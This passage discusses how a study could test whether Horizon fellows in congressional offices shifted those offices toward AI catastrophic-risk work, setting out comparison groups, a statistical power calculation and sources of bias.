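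A third set of offices, with technologists from TechCongress or AAAS, would help to separate Horizon's influence from that of any competent AI specialist, who may lead an office to write more about AI. If Horizon's offices became more active but addressed the same mix of problems as the third set, the fellows were mainly supplying expertise. If only Horizon's offices shifted towards catastrophic risk, that would suggest that Horizon's choice or training of fellows mattered. It would not show that Moskovitz or anyone at Coefficient Giving had told the fellows what to do.

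Chance could also hide a real effect. Suppose the study compares 15 offices, one for each congressional fellow in the Washington Examiner's count, with 30 others, and that the yearly change in an office's actions has a standard deviation of four. The standard error of the estimate is 4 × √(1/15 + 1/30), or about 1.3. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual significance level only if the effect were about 2.8 times the standard error, or roughly 3.5 actions a year. It would probably miss the effect of two in the example. Data on several years of fellows would give a more precise estimate, and a null result from a single year would be weak evidence that there was no effect.

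Even a large study would miss some influence, because a Horizon fellow who persuades a senator to drop an amendment leaves no public trace. Fellows also share drafts with staff in other offices, so they might change some of the comparison offices too. Both problems would make the measured effect too small, while offices' prior interest in AI would make it too large. Researchers could not tell from public records alone which error was greater. Interviews with legislative directors and dated drafts of a few bills would help, particularly from offices where the fellow arrived after the senator had taken a position.
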